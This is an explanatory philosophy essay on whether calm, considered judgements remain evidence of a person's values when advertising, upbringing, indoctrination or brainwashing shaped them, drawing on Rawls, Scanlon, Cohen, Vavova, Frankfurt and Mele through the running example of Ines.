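# Whether considered judgements remain evidence of a person's values when formed under external influence

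## What is a considered judgement, and what is it evidence of?

A considered judgement is one that a person makes calmly and confidently, with adequate information and nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The American philosopher John Rawls brought the term into moral theory in 1951. Welfare economists use a similar idea when they measure people's good by their informed preferences, as do doctors, guardians and trustees when they work out what somebody else would want. All of them treat careful judgements as evidence of what people value. But people form those judgements under the influence of advertising, upbringing, deprivation, persuasion and sometimes manipulation, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters.

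Suppose Ines, who is forty, thinks a successful life needs visible wealth, such as a house that visitors remark on and a car that the neighbours notice. She says so sincerely and calmly, and nobody is paying her for the answer. She has thought about it more than once and would probably say the same next year. She has also seen about thirty years of advertisements in which successful people own such things and unsuccessful people do not. Her judgement looks like good evidence of her values, but it also looks like something she absorbed from the advertisements.

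### Rawls's conditions

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) wanted principles for settling conflicts between people's interests. He planned to collect the moral judgements most likely to be sound, then look for principles that would give the same verdicts, case by case. The judgements would come from "competent moral judges", who have normal intelligence, know the facts, can imagine other people's interests from the inside, and are reasonable, which includes trying to know their own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings and allowing for them. He also set seven conditions on the judgements themselves.

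1. The judge is safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict. Nobody will punish them for deciding one way rather than the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it in any immediate and personal way.
3. The case is an actual conflict of interests, preferably a familiar and fairly easy one, so that the judge has had occasion to think about such things before.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
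5. The judge feels certain. Rawls calls this "certitude", to keep it apart from certainty, which is a logical relation between a proposition and its evidence.
6. The judgement is stable: competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
7. The judge has not reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle. Rawls wants to test principles against these judgements, and the test would be circular if the principles had produced them.

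*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, revised from the 1971 edition) shortens the list of conditions Rawls had set twenty years before the first edition. It sets aside judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. The remaining judgements come from someone with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to get the answer right, and Rawls expects these judgements to show our moral capacities "without distortion".

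Strictly applied, Rawls's 1951 procedure excludes Ines's judgement for two reasons. It offers principles only for judgements about the justice of actions, which Rawls separated from judgements about the worth of persons and the value of objects and activities. It is also restricted to judgements about actual cases, and hers is a general claim about lives. Rawls later loosened both limits. By 1974 he was counting judgements at every level of generality, and he says in the book that similar criteria pick out considered judgements of any kind.

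### Which influences get through

Other people can affect a judgement in different ways. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and leaves her to weigh them. An incentive, such as a bonus or a discount, changes what she stands to gain from a choice. Coercion changes her options with a threat so strong that nobody could reasonably expect her to resist. Manipulation bypasses or exploits her reasoning without force or honest argument, for example by making her feel guilty when she has done nothing wrong. Through socialisation, she slowly absorbs tastes and standards from family, school and the surrounding culture, many of them before she is old enough to weigh them.

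Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, says that distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, coercion and physical force is both important and difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who says that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The entry also warns against counting every non-rational influence as manipulation. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet may give a smoker no new information, but few people would say that it manipulates him. A single advertisement can combine several kinds of influence. It may state a car's price, offer a discount and show the car surrounded by admired people, and a child who sees thousands of such advertisements learns from them what success looks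 like.

Rawls's conditions deal well with some of this. Immunity from punishment excludes coercion, the ban on personal gain excludes incentives, the inquiry into facts excludes ignorance, and the demand for calm and care excludes panic and haste. But they do so only while the influence is at work. T. M. Scanlon (2003), in *Rawls on Justification*, sorts the main conditions into two groups, those about the circumstances in which a person judges and those about how she holds the judgement. Neither group concerns how she came by it. A conviction therefore passes if the person is now calm, sure of herself and in command of the facts, even if it came from a threat that ended twenty years ago, an upbringing, an ideology, a skilled speaker last spring, or a lifetime of advertisements. Ines meets every condition on the shorter list.

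Two of the 1951 requirements come closer to excluding Ines's judgement. One is that competent judges try to know their own leanings. This would help if Ines thought of her view of wealth as a leaning, but a standard absorbed in childhood can easily feel like a plain fact about the world. The other is the sixth condition, agreement among judges at other times and places, which would remove a conviction found only where the advertisements ran. Rawls expected individual predilections to cancel out once a theory covered many people's judgements on many cases. That works for errors that differ from person to person, but advertising pushes its whole audience the same way, so polling more of the audience doesn't reduce the bias, and only judges from outside could reveal it. The shorter list in the later book drops the sixth condition, and Rawls says that for the book's purposes only the views of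 the reader and the author count. The later version is therefore a weaker guard against shared influence than the earlier one.

The confidence condition may even make things worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes someone with far-right commitments who still feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. A filter for confidence discards the pull and keeps the commitments. If propaganda made those commitments firm, the filter favours the propaganda's influence. Scanlon treats the condition more mildly, as advice to begin with the firmest judgements and explain the hesitant ones later if possible. That version does less damage, provided the hesitant judgements are eventually considered.

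### Rawls on causes

In the 1951 paper, Rawls deliberately sets aside the question of where considered judgements come from. He says it makes no difference whether they arise from an intuition of moral properties or from emotional attitudes that psychological and social conditions have produced. Questions about actual causes, "while interesting, are irrelevant from the standpoint of the present method". He argues that the objectivity of moral judgements depends on whether a reasonable procedure exists for deciding which moral rules and decisions to accept, not on what caused the judgements. He compares this to the sciences, where a claim is objective because a reliable method can show it to be true.

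This is a good answer to the sceptic who says that ethics cannot be objective because feelings and customs cause our moral opinions, but a much poorer one for someone who wants to use a particular judgement as evidence. A chemist need not care where a hypothesis came from, because she can test it, but she should care where her instrument readings came from. In Rawls's method, principles correspond to the hypotheses and considered judgements to the readings.

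He does give causes some role. He includes the conditions about fear and gain because fear and partiality are known to cause bad judgement. He remarks that people would have little confidence in principles fitted to judgements made under duress. When a principle overrides a considered judgement, he thinks it desirable, though not essential, to find that the judgement came from a false belief or a narrow bias.

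In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls grants that the doubts people sometimes have about their moral attitudes, when they think about the psychological origins of those attitudes, can be sound. If early childhood, family history and class position largely account for a scruple, and nobody can say anything more on its behalf, then it has no claim to govern a person's life. He offers reassurance for people in a well-ordered society, which is one that a shared and public conception of justice effectively regulates. Moral education there follows principles that people would accept under fair conditions, and nobody owes their convictions to coercive indoctrination. Ines does not live in such a society, but she can still ask whether there is anything to say for her conviction besides how she came to hold it.

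### Reflective equilibrium, narrow and wide

Rawls's method is to seek reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches when she has revised her judgements and general principles until they agree. Ines might start by judging that a successful life needs visible wealth and that her cousin with the big house has succeeded. She also judges, less confidently, that her old schoolteacher succeeded, who lived in two rented rooms and taught half the town to read. She looks for a principle that would lead to all three judgements and tries "a life succeeds to the extent that other people can see the person has prospered". This fits the first two judgements but not the one about the teacher.

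To reach a narrow equilibrium, she makes the smallest change that brings her principle and judgements into agreement. She decides that she was being sentimental about the teacher, or she adds a clause about public esteem to the principle. Her conviction about wealth doesn't change. Rawls regards the result as a description of a person's outlook more or less as it stands, with some irregularities smoothed out.

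A wide equilibrium takes much more work. Ines has to consider rival principles, such as that a life succeeds when the person achieves her own aims, or when other people are better off for it. She also has to consider the arguments, asking whether wealth would matter if nobody could see it, and whether a convincing pretence of wealth would do just as well as the real thing. She has to consider background theories too, including what psychologists know about the effect of seeing the same message thousands of times. At the end she may have dropped the conviction, or kept it with better reasons than before. Rawls allows for both, and says that a person's outlook may shift radically. He doubts that anyone can complete the process, since nobody can examine every possible view and argument, so he settles for comparing the main known ones.

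Ines can therefore weigh the causes that Rawls excluded in 1951 as part of one more theory. They count only as far as she thinks they do, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a theory changes the equilibrium only if the person deliberating finds it convincing. If the advertisements also shaped the judgements she uses to assess advertising, she may see nothing to correct. Critics of the method have long complained that the judgements it is based on might simply be prejudices.

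### Describing an outlook or deciding what to believe

How much the advertisements matter depends on the purpose of reflective equilibrium, and Rawls's remarks support two readings, which Scanlon distinguishes. On the descriptive reading, the aim is to find out what a person's moral outlook is. Rawls encourages this reading when he compares moral theory with describing a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. On the deliberative reading, the aim is to find out what one should believe about morality. The filters are the same on both readings, but the reasons for them differ. Someone describing Ines's outlook discards her frightened judgements because fear hides it, while someone deliberating discards frightened judgements because frightened people get things wrong.

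The grammar comparison shows why upbringing need not be a problem for the describer. Speakers learn their grammar from the people around them, and nobody thinks this makes their judgements about sentences poor evidence of that grammar. If thirty years of advertisements gave Ines her outlook, her judgement about wealth still reflects that outlook accurately. An influence makes the description inaccurate when it leads her to give an answer that doesn't fit her outlook, as a moving film might for an evening. This assumes that she has a settled outlook. Scanlon notes that a describer can start by treating this as only a hypothesis, then check whether her answers show the regularity it predicts.

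For the deliberator, the same advertisements weaken the judgement as evidence. The advertisers wanted to sell cars and would have shown Ines the same pictures whether or not visible wealth makes a life successful, so her conviction that it does is very weak evidence that it is true. Influence can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a friend takes her through a sound argument an hour before an interviewer asks for her views. Her answer is now more likely to be right, but it is a worse guide to the outlook she has lived by for twenty years.

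Scanlon argues that the deliberative reading is primary. When a principle conflicts with some of a person's judgements, someone who only wanted to describe her views would keep whichever principle accounts for more of her judgements. Rawls instead expects the person to think again and perhaps change her mind about the judgement or the principle. Only she can do this, and she does it by asking what is true rather than what she currently thinks.

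This interpretation of Rawls is convincing, but it means that the descriptive reading does not make influence harmless. If Ines thought about the advertisements and dropped her conviction as a result, an accurate description of her outlook in equilibrium would have to leave the conviction out. An observer can avoid this by stopping at her first answer, but he is then describing Ines as she was before she reflected, which may not be what he wanted.

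### Three senses of "values"

What a person's calm answer is evidence of depends on what we mean by their values. We might mean their present attitudes, the things they now want, like and approve of. The answer is then close to direct evidence, and how they arrived at it hardly matters. This sense is the easiest to measure but the least interesting, since people also have attitudes they would give up after five minutes' thought.

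He might mean her settled commitments. On the account of welfare in Raibley's *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013), it is good for people to realise the goals, activities and relationships with which they strongly and stably identify. One interview cannot establish whether Ines identifies with the house and the car in this way. The observer would want to know whether she has organised her working life around them, and whether her conviction lasted through the years when she could afford neither. This test would rule out whims but not the influence of advertising, because decades of steady repetition could plausibly make an attitude stable. Raibley also lists, among the objections to such accounts, that a person's values may not fit their physical and emotional needs.

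The third possibility is that a person's values are what she would endorse on reflection. For Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, they are the principles and ends that she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. This is very close to a considered judgement and has the same gap, since it excludes self-deception but not deception by others. A stricter version would take her values to be whatever she would endorse after going through wide reflective equilibrium. Her judgement today would then be only a forecast of where she would end up, and its causes would matter a great deal, because learning about them could change her mind. Theories of autonomy disagree about whether a value that other people instilled in her can still be her own.

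A guardian who had to spend Ines's money for her could be confident that she wants the house. If he knew something about her life, he could be fairly confident that she is committed to having it. But he couldn't tell from her saying so today whether she would still want it after a year of honest thought about where the wish came from.

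## How does an outside influence change what a judgement shows?

An outside influence can affect Ines's judgement about wealth in three ways. It can make her misreport a value that has not changed, it can change the value, or it can give her a value where she had none. She may say the same sentence just as calmly in each case, but it would be evidence of something different each time.

Suppose Ines has always thought that a successful life is a useful one. She now works for a property developer whose staff all talk as if success meant a big house, and when somebody asks her about it at lunch, she agrees with them. She has misreported her value, which is unchanged, and her answer mostly shows what people at the table expect to hear. Levy, in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, argues that some people who report very strange beliefs, such as that the Earth is flat, are insincere. Westra, in *Symbolic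 Belief in Social Cognition*, argues that knowing what a person believes sometimes helps to predict what she will do and sometimes mainly reveals her social identity. But a misreport needn't be a lie. Levy also discusses philosophers who think that people with weird beliefs have mistaken their own imaginings for beliefs, and Ines could similarly mistake a familiar slogan for a conviction. Rawls's conditions for considered judgements exclude an answer that she gives for personal gain, but an honest misreport can meet all of them.

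Suppose that after ten years at the firm Ines really has come to think that success means wealth. Her answer is good evidence of what she values today but poor evidence of what she valued at thirty. Whether this is a problem depends on what the listener wants to know. A friend choosing her a present needs to know her current values, while somebody interpreting a letter of wishes she wrote at thirty needs to know her old ones. A change in values isn't in itself a distortion. People change their values after hearing good arguments, having children or falling ill, and nobody would want to correct for all of that. If anything is wrong with the firm's influence on Ines, it has to do with how the change came about, which is a question for theories of autonomy.

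Finally, Ines may never have thought about what makes a life successful until the advertisements gave her an answer when she was nine. An observer then can't recover an earlier value by correcting for the influence, because she had none. If she has lived by the advertisers' standard ever since, her judgement is evidence of a value she really holds, even though it came from advertising. Other influenced answers are short-lived. An interviewer asks whether the council should plant lime trees or plane trees on the high street, and mentions that most residents prefer limes. Ines, who has no opinion about trees, says limes. Her answer is evidence of very little besides what the interviewer said.

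An observer can partly tell these cases apart by removing the influence and asking again later. If Ines was misreporting, she should return to her old answer once she leaves the firm. If the firm changed her value, she should keep the new answer. If she made up an answer on the spot, her next one will probably depend on what the next interviewer mentions. The test is imperfect because a changed value can fade when nobody reinforces it, and someone who misreports for long enough may come to believe what she says.

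### The likelihood ratio

The strength of a judgement as evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability that a person would make the judgement if she holds the value, divided by the probability that she would make it if she does not. A ratio of 1 means that the judgement is equally likely either way, so it shows nothing. A ratio above 1 makes it evidence that she holds the value, and a ratio below 1 makes it evidence that she doesn't. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, says how to use the ratio:

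odds after the judgement = odds before the judgement × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the probability that she holds the value divided by the probability that she doesn't.

An observer who has just met Ines thinks she is as likely as not to value visible wealth, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Ines says that a successful life needs a big house. She might say this with nobody influencing her, or at the developer's lunch, where everyone agrees with her, or at dinner with old friends who despise showing off. The numbers below are illustrative.

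| Situation | Probability she says it if she holds the value | Probability she says it if she does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she holds the value, given that she says it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Pressure towards the judgement (the lunch) | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.25 | about 0.56 |
| Pressure against the judgement (the dinner) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 10 | about 0.91 |

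Suppose 100 of 200 people hold the value. At the lunch, 95 of those who hold it praise big houses, and so do 76 of those who don't, so only 95 of the 171 people who praise them hold the value. At the dinner, 44 people praise big houses, and 40 of them hold the value.

The pressure at the lunch has little effect on people who hold the value, who were likely to say so anyway, but it raises everyone else's probability of saying the same thing from 0.20 to 0.76. Influence weakens a judgement as evidence when it makes the judgement likely whether or not the person holds the value. Strong pressure need not have this effect. The friends' disapproval halves the probability that someone who holds the value will speak, but it divides everyone else's by five, so a judgement made against that disapproval is better evidence than one made under no pressure. Pressure against a judgement does not always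 make it better evidence. If their disapproval had halved both probabilities, the ratio between them would still be 4, the same as without pressure.

Silence is also evidence. If Ines says nothing about houses at the dinner, the probability that she holds the value falls only from 0.50 to about 0.38, because most people who hold it would also keep quiet there. If she says nothing at the lunch, the probability falls to about 0.17.

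Often the observer doesn't know whether there was any pressure. Suppose there is an even chance, whatever Ines's values are, that she spoke under the kind of pressure present at the lunch. The observer can then average the first two rows of the table, which gives probabilities of 0.875 and 0.48 and a ratio of about 1.8. Given her judgement, the probability that she holds the value is now about 65 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if the observer could rule out pressure.

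This model of misreporting treats Ines's value as fixed and lets the pressure affect only her answer. An influence that changes people's values affects the starting odds instead. Suppose advertising has raised the share of people who value visible wealth to 80 per cent, and they all answer as frankly as people under no pressure. The odds start at 4 to 1, her judgement raises them to 16 to 1, and the observer can be 94 per cent sure that she holds the value. But the observer may have wanted to know whether Ines would still endorse this value after long reflection, or whether wealth does make a life successful. The advertising makes her judgement likely whatever the answers to those questions are, so its ratio as evidence about them is much closer to 1.

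### The genetic fallacy

People who worry about their upbringing usually want to know whether their judgements are true. Suppose a friend tells Ines, "You only think that because of the advertisements." The friend is probably right that Ines would think differently if she had had a different childhood, but Ines might still wonder why that should bother her.

A traditional answer is that an outside influence shouldn't change what a judgement shows, because judging a belief merely by its origin is a mistake, known as the genetic fallacy. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives the example of passive smoking. Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that smoking harms bystanders, and when Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry pointed to the Nazi origins of such bans. This was a bad argument,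 because there is plenty of other evidence that smoke harms bystanders. Philosophers traditionally dismissed most arguments from a belief's origins as examples of this fallacy, but *Problems for Moral Debunkers* (2022) describes a recent revival of such arguments.

The charge of fallacy does not always apply, because a belief's origin is sometimes the only reason for holding it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is both part of the cause of his belief and his grounds for it. The online essay *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves people trust because they understand how the program searches for them, although they could never check the search. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, argues that appeals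 to origin succeed more often when they support a belief than when they discredit one. That seems right, since a reliable source gives people a reason to believe something, while finding out that a source is unreliable removes only that reason.

The friend would therefore commit a fallacy if she concluded that Ines's view is false, or if she ignored other support for it. Her remark doesn't weaken any arguments Ines can give that don't depend on the advertisements. But if Ines can only say that the view seems obvious, it matters a great deal why it seems obvious. Considered judgements often have only this kind of support, because Rawls wanted ones that people had not derived from principles. This makes them more vulnerable to questions about their origins than the conclusion of an explicit argument.

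### Oxford and Harvard

Upbringing can also affect which arguments a person finds convincing. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen describes his own case in *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000). In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work because moving from Montreal to Europe sounded more exciting. Oxford philosophers at the time placed great importance on the distinction between analytic truths, which are true purely because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on something more. Willard Van Orman Quine, at Harvard, had argued that there is no such distinction. Cohen did not want Quine to be right, but he also didn't want to believe anything just because he wanted to, so he worked hard at Quine's arguments and eventually decided that they were bad. Most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard came to the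 opposite conclusion, and Cohen could not believe that this was a coincidence. In some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think that the distinction is sound.

Cohen's case is a good test for considered judgements, because he had done everything Rawls could ask of him. He says his worry is about beliefs that have survived reflection. He imagines identical twins, separated at birth, who grow up devout, one as a Presbyterian and the other as a Catholic. Each has reasons for her faith and knows how to answer the other's objections. Their upbringing may not explain why they are Christians, since both might have good evidence for Christianity, but it does explain why one is a Catholic and the other isn't. Cohen grew up in a communist family and remained an uncompromising egalitarian. He admits that he would be disturbed to discover a twin, raised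 in a politically moderate home, who was untroubled by limited inequality.

Cohen turns the worry into an argument. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know that you have no good reason to prefer it. You have no good reason to prefer it if you cannot justifiably think that your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival. Many people can see that their grounds for the convictions they grew up with are no better than other people's grounds for different convictions. So those convictions are irrational. Cohen finds this conclusion hard to accept and isn't sure that the argument is sound, but he can't easily say what is wrong with it. He rejects the reply that each community knows a deeper case for its own view than outsiders do, because a believer who sees a deep case for her own side has no reason to suppose that the other side's case is any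 shallower when seen from within. Others might accept the conclusion and give up religious and strongly political beliefs, but Cohen answers that they would have to give up much more, including abstract theoretical beliefs like his own about analytic truth.

Even for Cohen, the fact that a different upbringing would have produced a different judgement is not enough to justify doubt. Someone raised among people who think the Earth is round would probably have believed it was flat if he had been raised among flat-earthers. Cohen says this needn't trouble such a person, because he can reasonably claim that his grounds are overwhelming. The argument applies when a person cannot honestly find any difference between herself and her opponents except their upbringing.

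### Independent reasons to doubt

White thinks Cohen should worry in this case because other clever and well-informed philosophers disagree with him, and that the origins of his belief are irrelevant. White considers a variant in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any students it had would reject the distinction. White accepts that Cohen's belief would still be in trouble, but argues that disagreement would still be the reason.

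Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, disagrees with White. She defines an irrelevant influence as one that has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Both disagreement and irrelevant influence can be evidence that a person has made a mistake, but either can occur without the other. If a dictator has brainwashed a whole population, they may all agree, but their agreement doesn't make their beliefs more trustworthy. This seems a strong reply to White, and it applies equally to neighbours who all grew up with the same advertisements.

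Vavova illustrates the worry with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video and then read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, a subject you know nothing about. The data convince you that they do. You then learn by email that the video shown to half of the participants contained subliminal cues, which led them to find the data compelling. The experimenters won't say which half you were in. You would be wrong to reason that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have seen the version without the cues. The email has raised the chance that someone biased you from a mere possibility to 50 per cent.

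Vavova concludes that people should lower their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. Being mistaken includes being biased, unreliable or overconfident, as well as being wrong. For Cohen, the result depends on what he knew about the two universities. He thought they were equally good at training philosophers. At least one group of students must be wrong about the distinction, and apart from the distinction itself he has no reason to think it is the Harvard group. So he should be less confident. But if Quine had been very charismatic and A. J. Ayer, his counterpart at Oxford, very dull, Cohen could reasonably have thought that Harvard students were more likely to be swayed by their teacher's charisma. He would then have had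 less reason to lower his confidence.

Schoenfield (2014) responds more gently in *Permission to Believe*, arguing that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational conclusion, and that accepting this removes some worries about upbringing. If two people weigh the evidence by different but equally reasonable standards, neither has to conclude that they have been irrational. This view is attractive for values, since reasonable people often seem to differ about them. But an influence can also cause someone to break her own standards, and Schoenfield thinks this may have happened to Cohen. It may have happened to Ines too. If she wouldn't normally believe a claim just because she had heard it thousands of times, she should ask whether she has any better reason for believing this one.

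### Indoctrination

DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, think that these accounts are too general. If someone tells a devout Christian that she believes only because of her upbringing, and she takes this as a reminder that other people disagree, she will probably feel that she has already allowed for that. Her upbringing may also have damaged her ability to consider the matter fairly. DiPaolo and Simpson think she should ask whether anyone indoctrinated her, and they list five practices to look for:

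- Teachers discourage critical questions about the belief.
- They present holding the belief as a matter of loyalty to a group.
- They encourage students to trust people who share the belief and distrust people who reject it.
- They train students to feel pride or joy in accepting it and fear or shame in rejecting it.
- They repeat it far more often than ordinary teaching requires.

Indoctrination is a matter of degree, and an education can involve some of these practices without the others. Teaching without giving reasons is not always indoctrination. A father who orders a toddler away from a hot stove is not indoctrinating her, because she can't yet follow the reasons and the order won't stop her from learning to follow them later.

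DiPaolo and Simpson make a stronger claim than Vavova. They say that indoctrination, as it actually occurs, is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces more false beliefs than true ones. Even a committed Christian should agree, since she thinks that most of the world's indoctrination teaches other religions or atheism. They compare learning that a belief came from indoctrination to learning that a surprising headline you believed came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The right response is to conclude that the headline is probably false, rather than just ignore it.

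Comparing indoctrination to *The Onion* seems too strong. Suppose there are ten rival creeds, only one of them true, and each is taught by indoctrination to a tenth of the world's children according to birthplace. Nine-tenths of the resulting beliefs are false. But a child would have learned the local creed whether it was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the teaching is no evidence either way. She should return to the confidence she would have had without it, and has no reason to go lower. A headline, by contrast, is more likely to appear in *The Onion* if it is false. Indoctrination would be similar if people used it mainly for doctrines that could not survive questioning. That is plausible, but it is a further claim about when people indoctrinate. DiPaolo and Simpson accept that their main argument would survive if indoctrination were merely unreliable. People would still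 have to lower their confidence, though usually by less.

It is not clear that the advertisements indoctrinated Ines. They were repetitive, and they tied wealth to pride and its absence to shame, but nobody punished her for asking questions. *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* defends an account based on the content of the teaching rather than the method. On this account, indoctrination instils closed-minded belief through content that makes it wrong to consider the alternatives seriously, and few car advertisements have such content. Ines doesn't need to settle the definition, though, because an influence that isn't indoctrination can still make a judgement likely whether or not it is true.

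### Setting suspect beliefs aside

Under Vavova's test, Ines sets aside her belief about wealth and uses her other beliefs to decide whether she is likely to be mistaken. She still has many beliefs to draw on, including her admiration for her old schoolteacher and whatever she knows about advertising. But other people also shaped that admiration, and her views about honesty, kindness and fairness. If she sets aside every moral belief that her upbringing could have distorted, she will have none left with which to judge whether any of them are mistaken.

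White sees this sort of danger in any general demand for independent support, and concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to endorse their own reasoning from within. Vavova replies that the danger comes from a stricter principle than hers, one that requires people to lower their confidence in a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. She imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he sets the distinction aside, he has nothing left to reason with. The stricter principle would still require him to revise his beliefs, while Vavova's would not, because he has no independent reason to think he is wrong. She argues that something can count as evidence of a mistake only in light of other beliefs that the person takes for granted.

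This avoids general scepticism, but it may require someone with one implanted belief to give it up, while allowing someone whose teachers implanted all of her beliefs to keep them. The more completely an upbringing shapes a person's beliefs, the fewer independent beliefs she has that could count against it. DiPaolo and Simpson offer some help with this problem by pointing out that a person can investigate how she was taught without first deciding which of her moral beliefs are true. She can ask her relatives what they remember, revisit her old school, or compare her education with that of people from other communities. DiPaolo and Simpson admit that this won't always work, since the most effective indoctrination hides the signs that it took place.

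Ines can also discount the pictures because the advertisers would have shown her the same ones whatever the truth about success. She can recognise this without knowing what makes a life successful, just as someone who finds a thermometer's needle stuck at 20 degrees knows to ignore it without knowing how warm the room is. She does have to assume that the pictures that sell cars are a poor guide to how to live. That is partly a judgement about values, but it doesn't depend on her view of wealth. Even if she is right, she has only learned to disregard one source, and she still has to work out what success is.

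Nobody doubts all of their moral beliefs in this way. Schoenfield (2022), in *Deferring to Doubt*, points out that people who doubt a belief consider how things seem with that belief set aside, then sometimes act on the result and sometimes go on believing regardless. Most people who learned as children that cruelty is wrong would go on believing it, even if they could not defend it without relying on any of their other moral beliefs. Yarandi (2023) describes intermediate "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief, and argues that the person then has a practical reason to try to settle the worry. Many of the things Ines learned from her parents and teachers are probably like this. Her view of wealth is more doubtful, because she has a specific reason to distrust its source.

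## When is a value a person's own if others shaped it?

Suppose Ines traces her view of wealth to the advertisements and still holds it. Her friend could stop asking whether the view is true and ask instead whether it is really hers. This is a question about autonomy, which most philosophers take to mean acting on motives, reasons and values of one's own. Almost everyone agrees that brainwashing undermines autonomy, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, philosophers disagree about how. Nobody creates their values from nothing, so a theory of autonomy has to explain what brainwashing does to people that an ordinary upbringing doesn't.

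On a structural account of autonomy, whether a value is a person's own depends only on how her mind is arranged now, while on a historical account it depends partly on how she acquired the value.

### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known structural account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He observed that people want to have some desires and to be without others. He called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving, so as to understand it better, but doesn't want to act on it. If someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

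Frankfurt illustrates the idea with two addicts who always give in to the drug. One hates his addiction and fights it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", never considers whether he wants his craving to move him. The unwilling addict sides with his desire to abstain, which makes that desire more truly his own. He can therefore meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his, even though the craving is in his own head.

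Frankfurt was writing about free will and moral responsibility, but other philosophers have treated his theory as an account of autonomy. In his later terms, a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it wholeheartedly. Ines meets this condition because she wants the house, is glad to be someone who wants it, and has no reservations. Frankfurt would therefore count the desire as hers regardless of the advertisements. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), he rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them. He argues that a person makes an attitude his own by identifying with it, whoever caused it, and that "the story of how we came to be" in our present situation is not what counts.

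This view is sensible for most of what people learn from others. A man whose mother taught him to be kind, and who is glad to be kind, would be puzzled to hear that his kindness was really hers.

### The regress

If second-order desires make a person's first-order desires her own, something has to make the second-order desires her own too. Ines may approve of wanting the house only because the advertisements taught her to admire people who want such things. A third-order desire could support the second-order one, but that desire would need support from a fourth-order one, and so on.

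Frankfurt originally answered that a decisive commitment ends the series of higher-order desires. If someone wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and he can properly insist that no further question arises. Gary Watson objected that this is just an arbitrary refusal to let the series continue. He also asked why someone couldn't be a wanton about her second-order desires, simply finding herself with them.

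*Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll 2004) discusses two further attempts by Frankfurt to explain when a value is a person's own. In the 1980s, Frankfurt compared making a commitment with checking a sum. A person could go on checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary if she has no doubts left and expects every further check to agree. But someone whose teacher told her that seven eights are fifty-four can also meet these conditions. She will get the same wrong total every time, so she is right to expect further checks to agree.

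In the 1990s Frankfurt relied on satisfaction instead of decision. A person identifies with a higher-order desire if she is satisfied with it, which means "simply having no interest in making changes". Since satisfaction isn't another desire, it needs no further desire to support it. Rostbøll accepts that this may stop the regress, but thinks it makes the free person closely resemble the wanton, who has no interest in making changes either. He argues that we can tell them apart only by knowing how the person came to be satisfied.

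Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory of autonomy in the 1970s, had already seen this danger and required "procedural independence", meaning that a person's identification with her desires must not itself come from manipulation, deception or the like. But this requirement makes it matter again how that identification came about, and it leaves open the hard question of which influences interfere with a person's reflection and which improve it.

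### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case to show that structure alone does not make a value a person's own. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth, after years of careful reflection, values many things above philosophy and thinks that long days in the office would ruin her life. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values overnight and remove any that compete with them. The next day Beth happily stays late to review a manuscript.

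Beth now identifies with her work as wholeheartedly as Ann does and is just as satisfied. If autonomy depended only on how a person's mind is arranged now, they would be equally autonomous. Mele thinks they plainly aren't, so something outside their present minds must matter, and the obvious candidate is how they acquired their values.

Frankfurt kept his position, adding only that a person's desires must be fairly well integrated with the rest of his mind, and then "it really does not matter how he got that way". This requirement doesn't distinguish the two women, because the brainwashers removed everything that would have clashed. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, argues more generally that brainwashers could condition someone so severely that she would develop her whole life along the lines they set, and the result would be perfectly coherent.

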